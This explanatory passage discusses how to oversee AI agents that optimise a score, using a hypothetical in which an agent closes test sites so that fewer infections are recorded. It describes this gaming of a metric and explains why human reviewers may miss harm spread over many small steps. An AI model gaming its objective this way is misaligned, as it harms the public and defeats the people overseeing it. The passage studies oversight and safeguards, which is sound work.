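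Limiting the agent's actions works better in this case. An agent that can distribute vaccines but not close test sites can't carry out the harmful plan, but it also can't move a site from a neighborhood with few infections to one with many. Even an agent that can only give advice affects the world if people follow it. Officials who saw only the predicted number of recorded cases might close the sites themselves.

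Replanning lets an agent correct wrong predictions, but it still pursues the same score. Human reviewers can catch a bad score if they see the full prediction and have time to study it. Reviewing 1,000 decisions a day at two minutes each would take about 33 hours, or more than four people's full-time work. Ammann wants mathematical guarantees so that AI can be used in areas that now need human oversight at every step, partly because such systems could work faster.

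Reviewers can also miss harm that is spread over many steps. Closing one quiet test site to save money looks reasonable, and so does closing the next. To catch this harm, they would have to review the whole plan and its predicted results. They would probably reject some good plans too, since a good plan, like one of AlphaZero's sacrifices, can look like a mistake until its benefits appear.
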